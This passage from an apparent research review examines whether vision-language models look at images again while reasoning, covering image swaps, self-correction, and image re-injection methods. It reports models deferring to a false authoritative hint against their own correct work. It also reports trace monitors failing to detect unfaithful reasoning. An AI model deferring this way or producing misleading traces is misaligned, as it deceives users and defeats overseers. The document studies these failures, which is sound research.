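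In one of their examples, two straight lines cross, angle 1 is 50°, and the question asks for angle 2, which is opposite angle 1 and so also 50°. Before Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking began to reason, its most likely answer was 50°. Its first step only restated that two lines intersect at a point, yet after that step its most likely answer was 130°. It then wrote that the two angles lie next to each other on a straight line, subtracted 50 from 180, and added "Let me check the choices". It found 130° among the options and never revisited angle 2's position in the figure.

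The model favoured the wrong answer before it had written anything false, so a mistaken sentence did not lead it there. Perhaps just starting a familiar kind of solution was enough to bring up the usual answer. The false statement about the figure came later and fitted the wrong answer.

#### How often reasoning corrects an answer

To measure whether reasoning helps, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues compared each model's answer before it reasoned with its answer afterward. They define the net gain as

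net gain = (wrong answers corrected ÷ all initially wrong answers) − (right answers overturned ÷ all initially right answers)

The net gain runs from −1, if reasoning overturns every right answer and corrects no wrong ones, to 1 in the opposite case. On the version of MathVerse that states the whole problem in text, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct was initially wrong on 164 questions and corrected 96 of them. It was initially right on 272 and overturned 30. Its net gain is 96/164 − 30/272, or 0.59 − 0.11 = 0.48.

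| Model and version of the problems | Right before reasoning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct, full text | 272 of 436 | 59% | 11% | 0.48 |
| 8B Thinking, full text | 127 of 436 | 60% | 4% | 0.56 |
| 8B Instruct, everything in the image | 153 of 436 | 52% | 31% | 0.21 |
| 8B Thinking, everything in the image | 108 of 436 | 49% | 15% | 0.35 |

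The paper reports larger corrective gains for thinking models, and the net gains above are consistent with this. The thinking model had the larger net gain because it overturned fewer right answers, while the two models corrected almost the same proportion of wrong ones. For both models, the net gain was smaller when the whole problem was in the image, where a second look should have helped most.

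The thinking model also started much lower. Without reasoning, it answered 29% and 25% of the questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. Most of its "corrections" were probably problems it solved for the first time, rather than readings of the figure that it reconsidered. The instruct model finished with more correct answers on the full-text problems, 338 to 307, and the two were level when everything was in the image.

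This helps explain how thinking models can gain more from reasoning and also lose more from an image swap. In the net-gain test, the initial answer is only a probe and never enters the model's text, so the model has no earlier argument to overturn. After a swap, its text already contains a complete one. A model that builds carefully on its earlier text and seldom abandons it would therefore do well in the net-gain test and badly after a swap. The low rate of overturned answers could come from the same persistence, which happens to help in that setting.

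### Hints and descriptions from the user

False text can also come from outside the model's reasoning. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues took the MathVerse problems that appear entirely in the image and added a written hint that pointed to a wrong option. They used only problems that a model usually answered correctly without a hint. They measured the hint's effect as the rise, in percentage points, in the share of responses that chose the suggested option.

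The tests covered Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL-Thinking, each in a smaller and a larger version. Hints that stated an answer outright consistently shifted the models' answers, even though the image contained all the information needed. A hint that credited the answer to a Stanford professor had more influence than one in which the user "reckoned" it was right. A line from a supposed debugging file, which indicated the answer only indirectly, had little effect on most models when it appeared as text.

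Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking confirmed its own correct answer when it reflected, but still followed the professor's wrong hint. The model correctly calculated the length of a tangent from the diagram as 2√3. It then noticed that the professor had given 6, wrote that it must have made a mistake, and solved the problem again by another method. It got 2√3 again, but answered 6 because the professor had said so.

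*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) suggests that checking an answer after reading false text may be less effective than examining the image first. Its test pairs each of 499 strange pictures, such as ice cream in a microwave, with a false sentence describing the scene one would normally expect. When GPT-5.1 received the picture and the false sentence together, it gave the answer that fitted the picture in 7.9% of cases. Drafting an answer and then verifying it raised this to 43.9%. The figure was 84.2% when the model first described the picture without seeing the sentence, and a second call then answered from the description and the sentence.

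The size of these differences is hard to interpret because many of the questions are about what is usual. One question is what food people usually heat in a microwave, and the answer marked correct is "ice cream". A model could see the ice cream and still answer "leftovers". GPT-5.1 scored only 26.3% even with no sentence, and an instruction to describe the picture may have helped mainly by clarifying what the question was about. The wording of the false text also mattered a lot. On 100 of the pictures with new false sentences from GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% when it received both together.

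More reasoning did not reliably solve these problems. Asking models to compare the picture and text step by step raised accuracy in GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, but lowered it in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct. Lai and Huang suggest that free reasoning can bring out visual evidence but also lets a model justify the false text.

### Whether a trace shows that the model used the image

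Often the only evidence of whether a model looked at an image is its reasoning trace. To test how well a trace shows this, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues gave the traces from their hint experiment to a monitor model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct. In one version, they told the monitor what the hint was and asked whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, they didn't mention a hint and asked whether the reasoning relied on the image.

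The second task is closer to what an ordinary reader faces, and its difficulty depended on the kind of model that wrote the trace. Qwen2.5-VL's traces were short and seldom mentioned the hint, but their contradictions were easy to spot. On an angle problem similar to the one in the swap experiment, with a label of 50°, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated 55°, noted that this was not among the options, and chose the hinted 90°. The monitor that knew about the hint concluded that the model had ignored the hint, while the other monitor correctly judged that the answer did not come from the image.

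The results were reversed for the thinking models. They often mentioned the hint, so a monitor checking for it could detect it. A monitor that wasn't checking for it tended to treat their long, detailed discussions of the diagram as proof that the answer was based on the diagram. It classified the tangent response as grounded in the image, although the final answer contradicted everything the model had worked out from the diagram.

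The monitor missed the problem in that example even though the trace openly included the model's reason for answering 6, and the monitor's instructions were to look for answers that abandon earlier observations. A careful human reader would have noticed. When the researchers tried a stronger monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, on one type of hint and two models, it performed only about as well as Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct.

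A reasoning trace can mislead a reader even when it describes real things in the picture. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) asks models about objects that are not there. In one trace, the model describes its nearest match as "a newspaper or a large magazine" and then assumes that the object it was asked about is present. It looks at the image in the sense that it finds something real and reports its position, but it never checks the question's assumption that the object exists.

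A trace can also make a model appear to use the image less than it does. Zhao and colleagues had a language model compare the conclusion of each trace with the answer that followed. After false openings, many correct answers came with reasoning that supported a different option. In one case, the trace gave a long argument that a room had one curtain, but the model then chose two, the correct answer. The models that best resisted false openings had the most mismatches between reasoning and answer, even on ordinary questions. Their answers may have drawn on the image directly while their reasoning followed what was already written. Reasoning and answers matched much more often in the commercial models, so their traces may be a better guide. However, a trace can agree with its answer and still misdescribe the picture.

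A sentence such as "looking at the figure again, the angle is 60°" is therefore weak evidence that the model looked again when 60° already appears earlier in the text. A detail that is new, correct and contradicts what the model wrote before is much better evidence, because the model is unlikely to have copied it. It also helps to check that the final answer uses the detail. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, corrections of this kind were rare, and many correct answers came from models that had said nothing about the error. A trace without a correction therefore doesn't show whether the model missed a conflict or used the image without mentioning it. Distinguishing the two requires a test such as an image swap.

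## Comparison with self-correction in text-only models

Text-only models also repeat mistakes after writing that they will check their work. If they did this as often as vision-language models, the swap test results would have little to do with images. A baseline comes from research on self-correction in text-only models, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback on whether it was right.

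### Revising an answer without feedback

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when asked to review them. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), later critics noted that some reported successes at self-correction had depended on information about the correct answers. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train models to correct their mistakes.

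Stav and colleagues looked for tasks on which revision helps without special training. Five models answered questions and then reconsidered their answers, with no tools or hints. One task was SAT, which asks for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. The study also used difficult reasoning tasks from BBEH, expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and three word games. The word games were scored differently and are not in the table below.

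| Task | Wrong answers made right (share of all questions) | Right answers made wrong (share of all questions) |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 3.0% to 32.5% | 0% to 2.1% |
| BBEH, open-ended | 1.8% to 14.8% | 0.4% to 9.6% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 4.0% to 15.5% | 2.9% to 13.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 9.0% to 15.5% | 6.0% to 9.3% |

On SAT, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong, so it gained little. Across the parts of BBEH, revision tended to help more where two other language models rated the answers easier to check (ρ = 0.65). The study did not compare revision with a fresh second attempt, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

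By this standard, a misread label should be one of the easiest mistakes to correct. The figure stays in the context, as the formula does, and comparing one number with one label takes less work than checking a whole formula. But in these experiments the model received a prompt to revise. That is closer to a user asking the model to look again, which did help in the swap tests, than to a sentence the model writes in the middle of its reasoning.

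Stronger models may also be worse at correcting themselves. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarizes a finding by Li that weaker language models correct a larger share of their own errors because stronger models make deeper errors. This could partly explain why thinking models lost more than instruct models when the image changed. Figures from Stav and colleagues only partly support Li's finding. The Gemini Pro models corrected about 9% of their wrong answers on open-ended BBEH, the lowest rate of the five, but 25% on the multiple-choice part, the second highest.

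### How often reflection changes an answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied the reflection that reasoning models write without a new prompt. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight text-only models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. They used another language model to mark each point where a reasoning trace reached an answer, and counted everything after the first answer as reflection.

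More than 90% of the reflections kept a correct answer or repeated the same wrong one. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *FoE* (2026), a later paper on large reasoning models, likewise argues that the first solution a model produces is the best.

These percentages make reflection look less useful than it is, because confirming a correct answer is the right thing to do. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 80 problems out of 100 and reflection raises this to 82. Reflection has fixed a net 2 of the 20 wrong answers, or 10%. The definition also leaves out mistakes that a model catches before it reaches an answer. Even so, a text-only model that spends a third of its output on reflection and fixes a tenth of its errors is mostly repeating itself.

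Kang and colleagues also tested what a model learns from reflective text. They made six training sets by cutting reasoning traces off after the first through sixth answers, with the same number of tokens in each set, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on traces with six answers than on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3.

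#### What "wait" indicates

Counting words such as "wait" can give different results from counting repeated answers. Kang and colleagues, who counted repeated answers, found more reflection on easy problems than on hard ones. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), however, reports that GPT-OSS and Qwen3 thinking models used words such as "wait" and "check" more often as problems got harder. Both findings can be true because a word count includes doubts that come before the first answer, and models take longer to reach an answer on hard problems.

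*Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of "wait" by whether the word comes before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, it tends to introduce an extension or reconsideration of the argument, while after the jump it mostly introduces a check or restatement of something already settled. A "wait" after the jump would probably change little, whether or not the problem has a figure.

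Text-only models usually learn the word "wait" from training text. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied when in training these models begin to write it. They examined 18 cases in which they or other developers had used reinforcement learning to train a base model that did not use the word. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 cases. In OLMo-3, whose developers released each stage of its training, the rate of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a middle stage that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised it further.

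This supports the idea that models acquire reflective wording as a style, but the word can also respond to real errors. Kou and colleagues gave models a series of correct steps, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and recorded how often "wait" or a similar word followed within two sentences. They measured how well the word separated the two cases by

d′ = z(rate after an error) − z(rate after correct steps)

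where z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve. A model that writes "wait" equally often in both cases gets zero. In OLMo-3, one course of reinforcement learning made the word a more sensitive sign of an error, but also made the model readier to write it when nothing was wrong.

A visual version of this test would compare how often a model writes "let me check the figure" after reading a label correctly and after misreading one. The closest result so far is from Jin and colleagues' test with mosaics, in which the wording changed in response to a visual problem but the answer usually did not.

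### The same error in the response and in the user's message

A model might fail to correct an error because it cannot recognize the error, or because it does not check its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in the model's own response or in the user's message. In the simplest case, the error was the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. One model corrected this statement when it came from the user, but ended its response without comment when the statement was its own.

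Tsui calls the difference a "blind spot" and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the response ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B correctly answered 59.9% of a set of word problems when the error was in its own response and 69.2% when the error was in the user's message. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.599/0.692, or about 13%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has not had the same training on reasoning traces, the blind spot was 97%.

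The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models and three sets of problems, from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average. The added word raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy in non-thinking mode from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% in thinking mode. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Part of this effect may occur because "Wait" makes the model keep writing after it has stated its answer, when it would usually stop. "But" and "However" also helped, though less, so the choice of word matters. Testing a neutral sentence like the one Fan and colleagues used in the swap test would show how much of the gain comes from continuing alone.

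The large percentages also come from tests with planted errors, most of which the models could recognize. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving an error into the user's message therefore does little to help models correct ordinary mistakes. The models may have lacked the knowledge to find the errors they missed, or may have judged them correct wherever they appeared.

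#### Training and the source of a statement

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The median example in several common instruction-training data sets contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while the medians in two sets of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The reduction extended to mathematics problems, although most of the traces were not about mathematics.

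There is also evidence that models represent internally whose statement they are processing. Tsui computed the average difference between a model's internal vectors when an error was in its own response and when it was in the user's message. In small Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, subtracting a multiple of that difference while the model processed its own error made the model more likely to correct it. Adding "Wait" barely shifted the vectors in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

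This fits the difference between a user request and a reflective statement in the swap tests, and suggests that the difference is not specific to images. A user's message may change how the model treats the earlier text, in addition to instructing it to look at the figure.

### Votes, verification and "aha moments" with images

In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether vision-language models can check their own answers, as text-only models are said to. They used 754 geometry problems from GeoQA and 1,000 questions from MathVista to test Qwen2-VL-2B and five models trained by reinforcement learning.

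Each model wrote four or eight responses to a question, and the researchers chose among them in two ways. A majority vote took the most common answer. In self-verified selection, the model received all its responses together, with or without the image, and picked the best one. Majority voting succeeds whenever the correct answer is the most common one, but self-verified selection requires the model to recognize a good answer.

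Voting beat both kinds of verifier in 19 of 20 comparisons across the five trained models, both benchmarks and both numbers of responses. With four responses on GeoQA, voting raised accuracy by 1.8 to 4.5 points over a single response. Self-verification with the image raised it by as much as 4.9 points in R1-VL-7B but lowered it from 44.2% to 27.5% in VLAA-Thinker-3B.

A failure to recognize good answers can't explain that large a fall, because picking a response at random should score about as well as a single response. Wu and colleagues explain that the VLAA models tended to solve the problem again when told to choose, so their scores partly measure a failure to follow the instruction.

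Wu and colleagues contrast the advantage of voting with earlier findings that text-only models are often better at verifying answers than at producing them. But they tested no text-only model on comparable problems, so the contrast relies on studies that used different tasks and verifiers. The advantage of voting shows that these models verify poorly, but it doesn't show that images are the reason.

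#### Verification without the image

The paper's most striking claim is that the verifier "counterintuitively performs better without the image input". If that were generally true, the image would be worse than useless for checking. The results are much more mixed. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the verifier did not receive the image:

| Model | GeoQA, 4 responses | GeoQA, 8 responses | MathVista, 4 responses | MathVista, 8 responses |
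|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | −0.7 | −1.0 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| R1-VL-7B | −0.6 | +0.4 | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | +4.1 | +4.5 | +1.8 | −3.3 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | +1.9 | +0.6 | −7.3 | −4.3 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −2.5 |
| Average | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.1 | −1.4 |

Across the 20 comparisons in the table, the verifier did better without the image in ten, worse in nine, and equally well in one. Leaving out the image raised accuracy by an average of 0.1 points. Qwen2-VL-2B, which appears only in the test with four responses on GeoQA, did slightly worse without the image, so including it brings the count to ten better and ten worse.

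Wu and colleagues write that the effect is particularly clear on GeoQA, but the largest gains there come from VLAA-Thinker-3B, the model that did worst at choosing a response at all. The strongest evidence for the claim is R1-VL-7B's result on MathVista, but VLAA-Thinker-7B's results are just as clear evidence against it. In their discussion, the researchers say more accurately that models "sometimes" verify better without the image.

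Having the image seems to have made almost no difference on average. This is notable because a verifier that compared each response with the figure should have gained from seeing it. However, the responses describe the figure, and four or eight descriptions that mostly agree can be a good guide to what it shows. The test therefore measures how much the image adds when a model already has several descriptions of it. A model with only one description, and a mistaken one, would need more from the image.

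#### Accuracy of answers with "aha moments"

Wu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o to find "aha moments", passages in which a model backtracked or checked a step. For each selection method, they calculated how often the selected answers with such passages were correct, and they reported the highest figure. The table compares that figure with the same method's overall accuracy on GeoQA, which appears to be the benchmark they used.

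| Model | Accuracy of answers with an "aha moment" | Overall accuracy with the same method |
|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 28.1% | 31.0% |
| R1-VL-7B | 49.5% | 44.6% |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 48.4% | 45.1% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 65.5% | 61.9% |

The paper concludes that these moments do not lead to higher accuracy, but answers that contained them were more accurate in three of the five models, by 3.3 to 4.9 points. These differences don't establish whether reflection helped, because choosing the best figure for each model favours high numbers and models may reflect more on certain kinds of problem.

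For questions where the selected answer was wrong, the researchers also checked whether any unselected response had an "aha moment" and was right. They found one for 2.7% of these questions in R1-VL-2B and 19.5% in VL-Rethinker-7B. This measures whether another attempt succeeded, and it depends heavily on how often a model writes "aha moments". A better test would compare the answers just before and just after a reflective passage, as Kang and colleagues did for text. It would also need human labels, because Kou and colleagues found that using language models to judge revision can reverse the trends that human judges see.

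### Extra reasoning in the leading models of 2026

The models in these experiments are mostly small, and several are more than a year old. For recent leading models, the best comparison between text and images comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly in each of four attempts.

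The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt and passed an average of 85.8% of the families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark. Extra reasoning produced much smaller gains on perception than on text and symbolic tasks.

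Questions with images account for 73% of the errors but also 58% of the benchmark (316 of 544 questions), so they are only somewhat over-represented among the errors. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the two largest groups of errors are misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Each family of questions grew from one that at least one of five models had failed in mid-2026, so the benchmark over-represents the kinds of questions those models got wrong.

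This measures reasoning effort, not whether a model attends to the image again. A higher effort setting makes a model write more before it answers, but doesn't show whether the extra text draws on the image again, repeats an earlier reading of it or discusses something else. Gains on perception would be small if models didn't look again, but also if they did and the first encoding had already lost the detail.

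If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The leading models passed far more than 61% of families, so their mistakes must be concentrated in particular questions. Some images therefore remain hard across attempts, and a second look at the same visual tokens may not help with those.

Even when a model actually looks at the image again, its answer may not improve. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models tools to inspect scientific images and run code, and counts their tool calls. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored about the same, 60% and 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many calls per task. This compares different models, so it can't show whether either would have done worse with fewer inspections.

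### Which failures are specific to images

The two bodies of research agree on some points and seem to conflict on others:

| Point of comparison | Text-only models | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the first answer | More than 90% of reflections after the first answer confirm it | Revisions are rare, and old reasoning makes correction less likely |
| Adding "wait" | Removes most of the blind spot in non-reasoning models | "Wait, let me check the figure again" works no better than a neutral sentence |
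| Message from the user | Models correct errors in it that they leave in their own responses | A request to look again raises accuracy after an image swap |
| Longer reasoning | Reflection after the first answer adds 1.4 to 3.5 points | Judgements of claims about the image can approach guessing |
| Evidence for a correction | Usually in the text, or in what the model knows | In the visual tokens, unless the text already describes the detail correctly |

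The clearest failure that vision-language models share with text-only models is anchoring, the tendency to keep a first answer. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that vision-language models rarely changed a wrong answer to a right one, or a right answer to a wrong one. They mostly kept their first response, much like the text-only models that Kang and colleagues studied. Anchoring can be explained without reference to vision, but it helps explain why swapping the image so often fails to change the answer.

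The source of a message also matters in both cases. The models did more to correct an error when the user's message called attention to it. The experiments do not match exactly, because Tsui changed where the error appeared, while Shi and colleagues changed where the request appeared.

The evidence differs most on the effect of "wait". The word greatly improved text-only instruct models, whereas in Fan and colleagues' tests a whole sentence about checking the figure made almost no difference, even in instruct models. Reasoning models also recovered better than non-reasoning models from errors planted in text, but worse after an image swap.

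Some of this gap could come from differences between the tests. In the swap tests, the model had to overturn a complete solution of its own, whereas many of the errors in Tsui's tests were single wrong answers to trivial questions. The neutral sentence also made the model continue, which may be much of what "wait" does in text. So it is too early to conclude that "wait" helps with text but not with images.

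There is even less evidence for comparing the effects of reasoning length. Tian and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's judgements about an image got worse as its reasoning grew longer, but none of these studies asked a text-only model similar questions about a passage it had read several hundred words earlier. The recommendation model that lost track of a user's history shows that generated text can crowd out other text too, but how much faster it crowds out an image is unknown.

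The most plausible reason for a failure specific to images is that the evidence is in the image rather than in the model's knowledge or its own text. A model can correct 1 + 1 = 3 from what it knows, and can often find a mistake in algebra by redoing the calculation from what it has written, but it has to look at the image to find out that a label shows 50°. Vision-language models sometimes correct a false statement without using the image. In one case that Zhao and colleagues describe, a model rejected the claim that a kite was lower than a volleyball on the grounds that kites usually fly high. By the same reasoning, it would have rejected the claim even if the kite had been lower in the picture.

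Most text-only tests therefore don't require the model to reread a fact it cannot work out, which would be the proper equivalent of looking at the figure again. A matched experiment could use the angle problem in two forms, with the 60° either printed in the question or shown only in the figure. After the model had solved it, the researchers would change the number to 50° in the same place and add the same sentence about checking. If the model missed both changes equally often, the cause would be that it generally relies on its own text, whereas if it missed only the change in the figure, the failure would be visual. None of the studies discussed here included such a test.

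The closest existing evidence is the MathVerse comparison by Sánchez Villegas and colleagues. Reasoning improved the answers of the Qwen3-VL-8B models less when the whole problem was in the image than when it was all in text. But those models had no earlier solution to correct, and the difference could be explained just as well by their misreading the image the first time as by their not looking again.

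## Supplying the image again during reasoning

Researchers can test whether words about checking are enough by putting the image back into the context when the model writes them. If answers improve more than they do with the words alone, the words were not enough. In a small test by Tian and colleagues, a low-resolution copy of the image helped about twice as much as a sentence about looking, which suggested that the words were not enough. Other groups have built methods around image re-injection, mainly to raise benchmark scores, but their comparisons between versions also work as experiments on this question.

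### What a copy can do that the original cannot

Peng, Lv and Hu (2026) point out in *ReGround* that an unchanged vision encoder produces the same visual tokens for a copy of the image as for the original. But the tokens of a copy placed after the reasoning can attend to that reasoning. If the model has just written "I should check the label at F", the vectors for the copy's tokens can depend on what needs checking, and later tokens can draw on those vectors.

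A second copy of the image can also make up for a limit on attention between patches. In Qwen3-VL's language model, a patch can attend only to the patches before it, but every patch of a copy can attend to the whole original, as Abhinandan and colleagues explain. Gemma models already let an image's patches attend to each other in both directions, so a copy should help them less.

In practice, the benefit of these richer vectors seems modest. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that contains the image followed by the question, then repeats both in the same order. In the main test, the average score over 12 benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 1.7 points in all 12 models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. In additional tests of three newer open models, the average gains were larger, at 1.6 to 4.0 points.

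For the nine open models in the main test, they also varied what the prompt repeated. An extra image before the question, which the model processes without having read the question, raised the average by 0.4 points. An extra image after the question raised it by 0.5, and repeating the question after that image brought the gain to 0.8. Processing the extra image after reading the question therefore helped little by itself, except in Qwen2.5-VL, where moving the extra image after the question increased the gain from 0.4 to 0.8.

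Extra tokens can also help by giving the model more positions in which to store and combine information, even if it doesn't look at the image again. Zhang and colleagues put a blank white image between two copies of the question. On reasoning tasks, MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 1.6 points higher with the white image than with the repeated question alone, and 1.1 points higher than with a second copy of the real image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained almost nothing from the white image and did 1.9 points better with the real one. But a white image is a poor control for Qwen, possibly because all of the image's visual tokens are identical. In a separate test, Qwen models stored useful information in the tokens of a random-noise image but hardly any in those of a white one.

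In these tests the copy came before the model's reasoning, so the model could use only the question, not its reasoning, when processing the copy. But the results suggest that reasoning doesn't provide the same benefit as a copy. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 1.3 points from the copy when it answered directly and 1.4 when it could reason first. In the text-only Qwen2.5-32B, the gain from repeating the question fell from 3.1 points to 0.7 when the model could reason.

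### Copying the image at each reflection

Chu and colleagues inserted the copy during the reasoning itself. To build Qwen Look Again, they first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate 2,000 worked examples, to each of which GPT-4o had added one reflective passage between special markers. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems then rewarded correct answers, the right format and passages of a moderate length. For N passages with L tokens in total, the length reward was

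1 − |L/N − 100| / 100

which is highest when the passages average 100 tokens. The model learned to reflect more often and more briefly, and it left some of the passages empty. It then answered 40,000 further questions. After other models and human reviewers had corrected the answers, the researchers used them to train the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

In this last stage, and whenever the finished model runs, the software inserts visual tokens just before each reflective passage. One version copies all of the image's visual tokens. The other, called routing, copies only the half that have received the highest average attention from the text generated so far.

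The table compares these versions on MMMU (college-level questions in many subjects), MMStar and CHAIR (the percentage of objects named in the final answer that are not in the photograph).

| Version | MMMU | MMStar | CHAIR (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6 | 63.9 | 9.4 |
| Original model told to reflect, with copying | 57.2 | 62.2 | 6.4 |
| Trained, reflective words only | 58.8 | 64.2 | 8.7 |
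| Trained, image copy only | 56.1 | 63.3 | 8.4 |
| Trained, words and the most attended half | 59.1 | 64.6 | 5.6 |
| Trained, words and full copy | 60.3 | 65.9 | 3.7 |

Training the model to reflect only in words hardly improved it. Adding the copy of the image cut hallucinated objects by more than half, which is the clearest sign in this study that reflecting in words was not enough. On MMMU, adding the copy raised the score by only 1.5 points, or about 14 questions if the researchers used the usual 900-question validation set.

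The fall in CHAIR may also overstate the benefit, because a model can lower its score by naming fewer objects. POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in a photograph, is harder to improve through caution alone. The POPE score was 88.7 for the original model, 88.4 with words only and 90.2 with the full copy.

The copy did not work by itself either. In the "image copy only" version, the software inserted the visual tokens and immediately closed the reflective passage, so the model wrote nothing about the image. MMMU accuracy fell below the original model's, and CHAIR improved only slightly. The model may need to write about the image for the copy to be useful.

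Both single-ingredient versions may have been at a disadvantage, though. The appendix describes the "words only" version as the finished model with copying switched off, while the main text describes it as a model trained without copying. If the appendix is right, the model was trained with an image at that point, and removing it could itself hurt performance. In the other version, closing the passage early could have the same effect.

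#### Why a quarter of the image did harm

Chu and colleagues also varied the share of visual tokens that routing inserted. Inserting the most attended quarter lowered MMMU accuracy from 58.8% with none inserted to 55.6%, and scores on the three other benchmarks in this test also fell. MMMU accuracy was 59.1% with half of the tokens, 59.5% with three-quarters and 60.3% with all of them.

Dilution can't explain this, because even a quarter of the visual tokens raises the image's share of the context and should have helped a little. Routing is also poorly suited to catching mistakes, because it picks the patches that the model has already attended to most, and these are unlikely to include a label that the model overlooked. In one of the paper's examples, a model with a full copy attended to two benches in a photograph where it had first attended to only one. Access to overlooked patches may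 be why full copying did better than routing, but it doesn't explain why copying a quarter of the tokens did worse than copying none. Perhaps the model had trouble interpreting scattered pieces of a picture.

### What to look for the second time

In ReGround, a method by Peng and colleagues, the model can end a first round of reasoning by writing a short cue about what needs checking, such as whether the line DE is parallel to BC. The software then supplies the same image in a new turn of the dialogue, and the model reasons again before it answers.

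The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 68,477 examples. A larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the cues under instructions not to reveal the answers. About half of the examples contained no second look, so that the smaller model would also learn when to leave an answer unchanged. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer after a second look, 0.6 for a correct answer without one, 0.4 for a wrong answer after a second look and −0.1 for a wrong answer without one.

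To separate the effect of the image from that of the training, they also trained versions whose second round contained only text:

| Version | MathVista | MathVision | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.2 | 27.0 | 64.7 |
| Trained on one round of reasoning | 68.8 | 27.4 | 66.1 |
| Second round, text only | 69.1 | 27.6 | 66.8 |
| Second round, with the image | 70.6 | 28.7 | 69.7 |
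| Text only, plus reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 28.2 | 68.3 |
| With the image, plus reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 29.8 | 71.5 |

Supplying the image again added between 1.1 and 3.2 points to otherwise similar training. This agrees with Qwen Look Again's result, and the benefit was again largest on the hallucination benchmark. However, the text-only version with reinforcement learning achieved about half of the full method's gain, so much of the improvement did not depend on a new copy of the image. The new turn may also have contributed, since user requests in a new turn helped in the swap tests, but the paper doesn't specify whether the text-only version had one.

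The wording of the cue mattered even more than the image. The researchers kept the second looks at the same points and changed only what the cue said:

| Cue before the image | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second look | 68.2 | 35.5 | 27.0 | 64.7 |
| "Please look at the image again carefully." | 67.4 | 36.1 | 27.2 | 62.6 |
| The model's own specific cue | 72.0 | 40.0 | 29.8 | 71.5 |
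| A specific cue from the 72B model | 72.4 | 41.2 | 30.5 | 73.3 |

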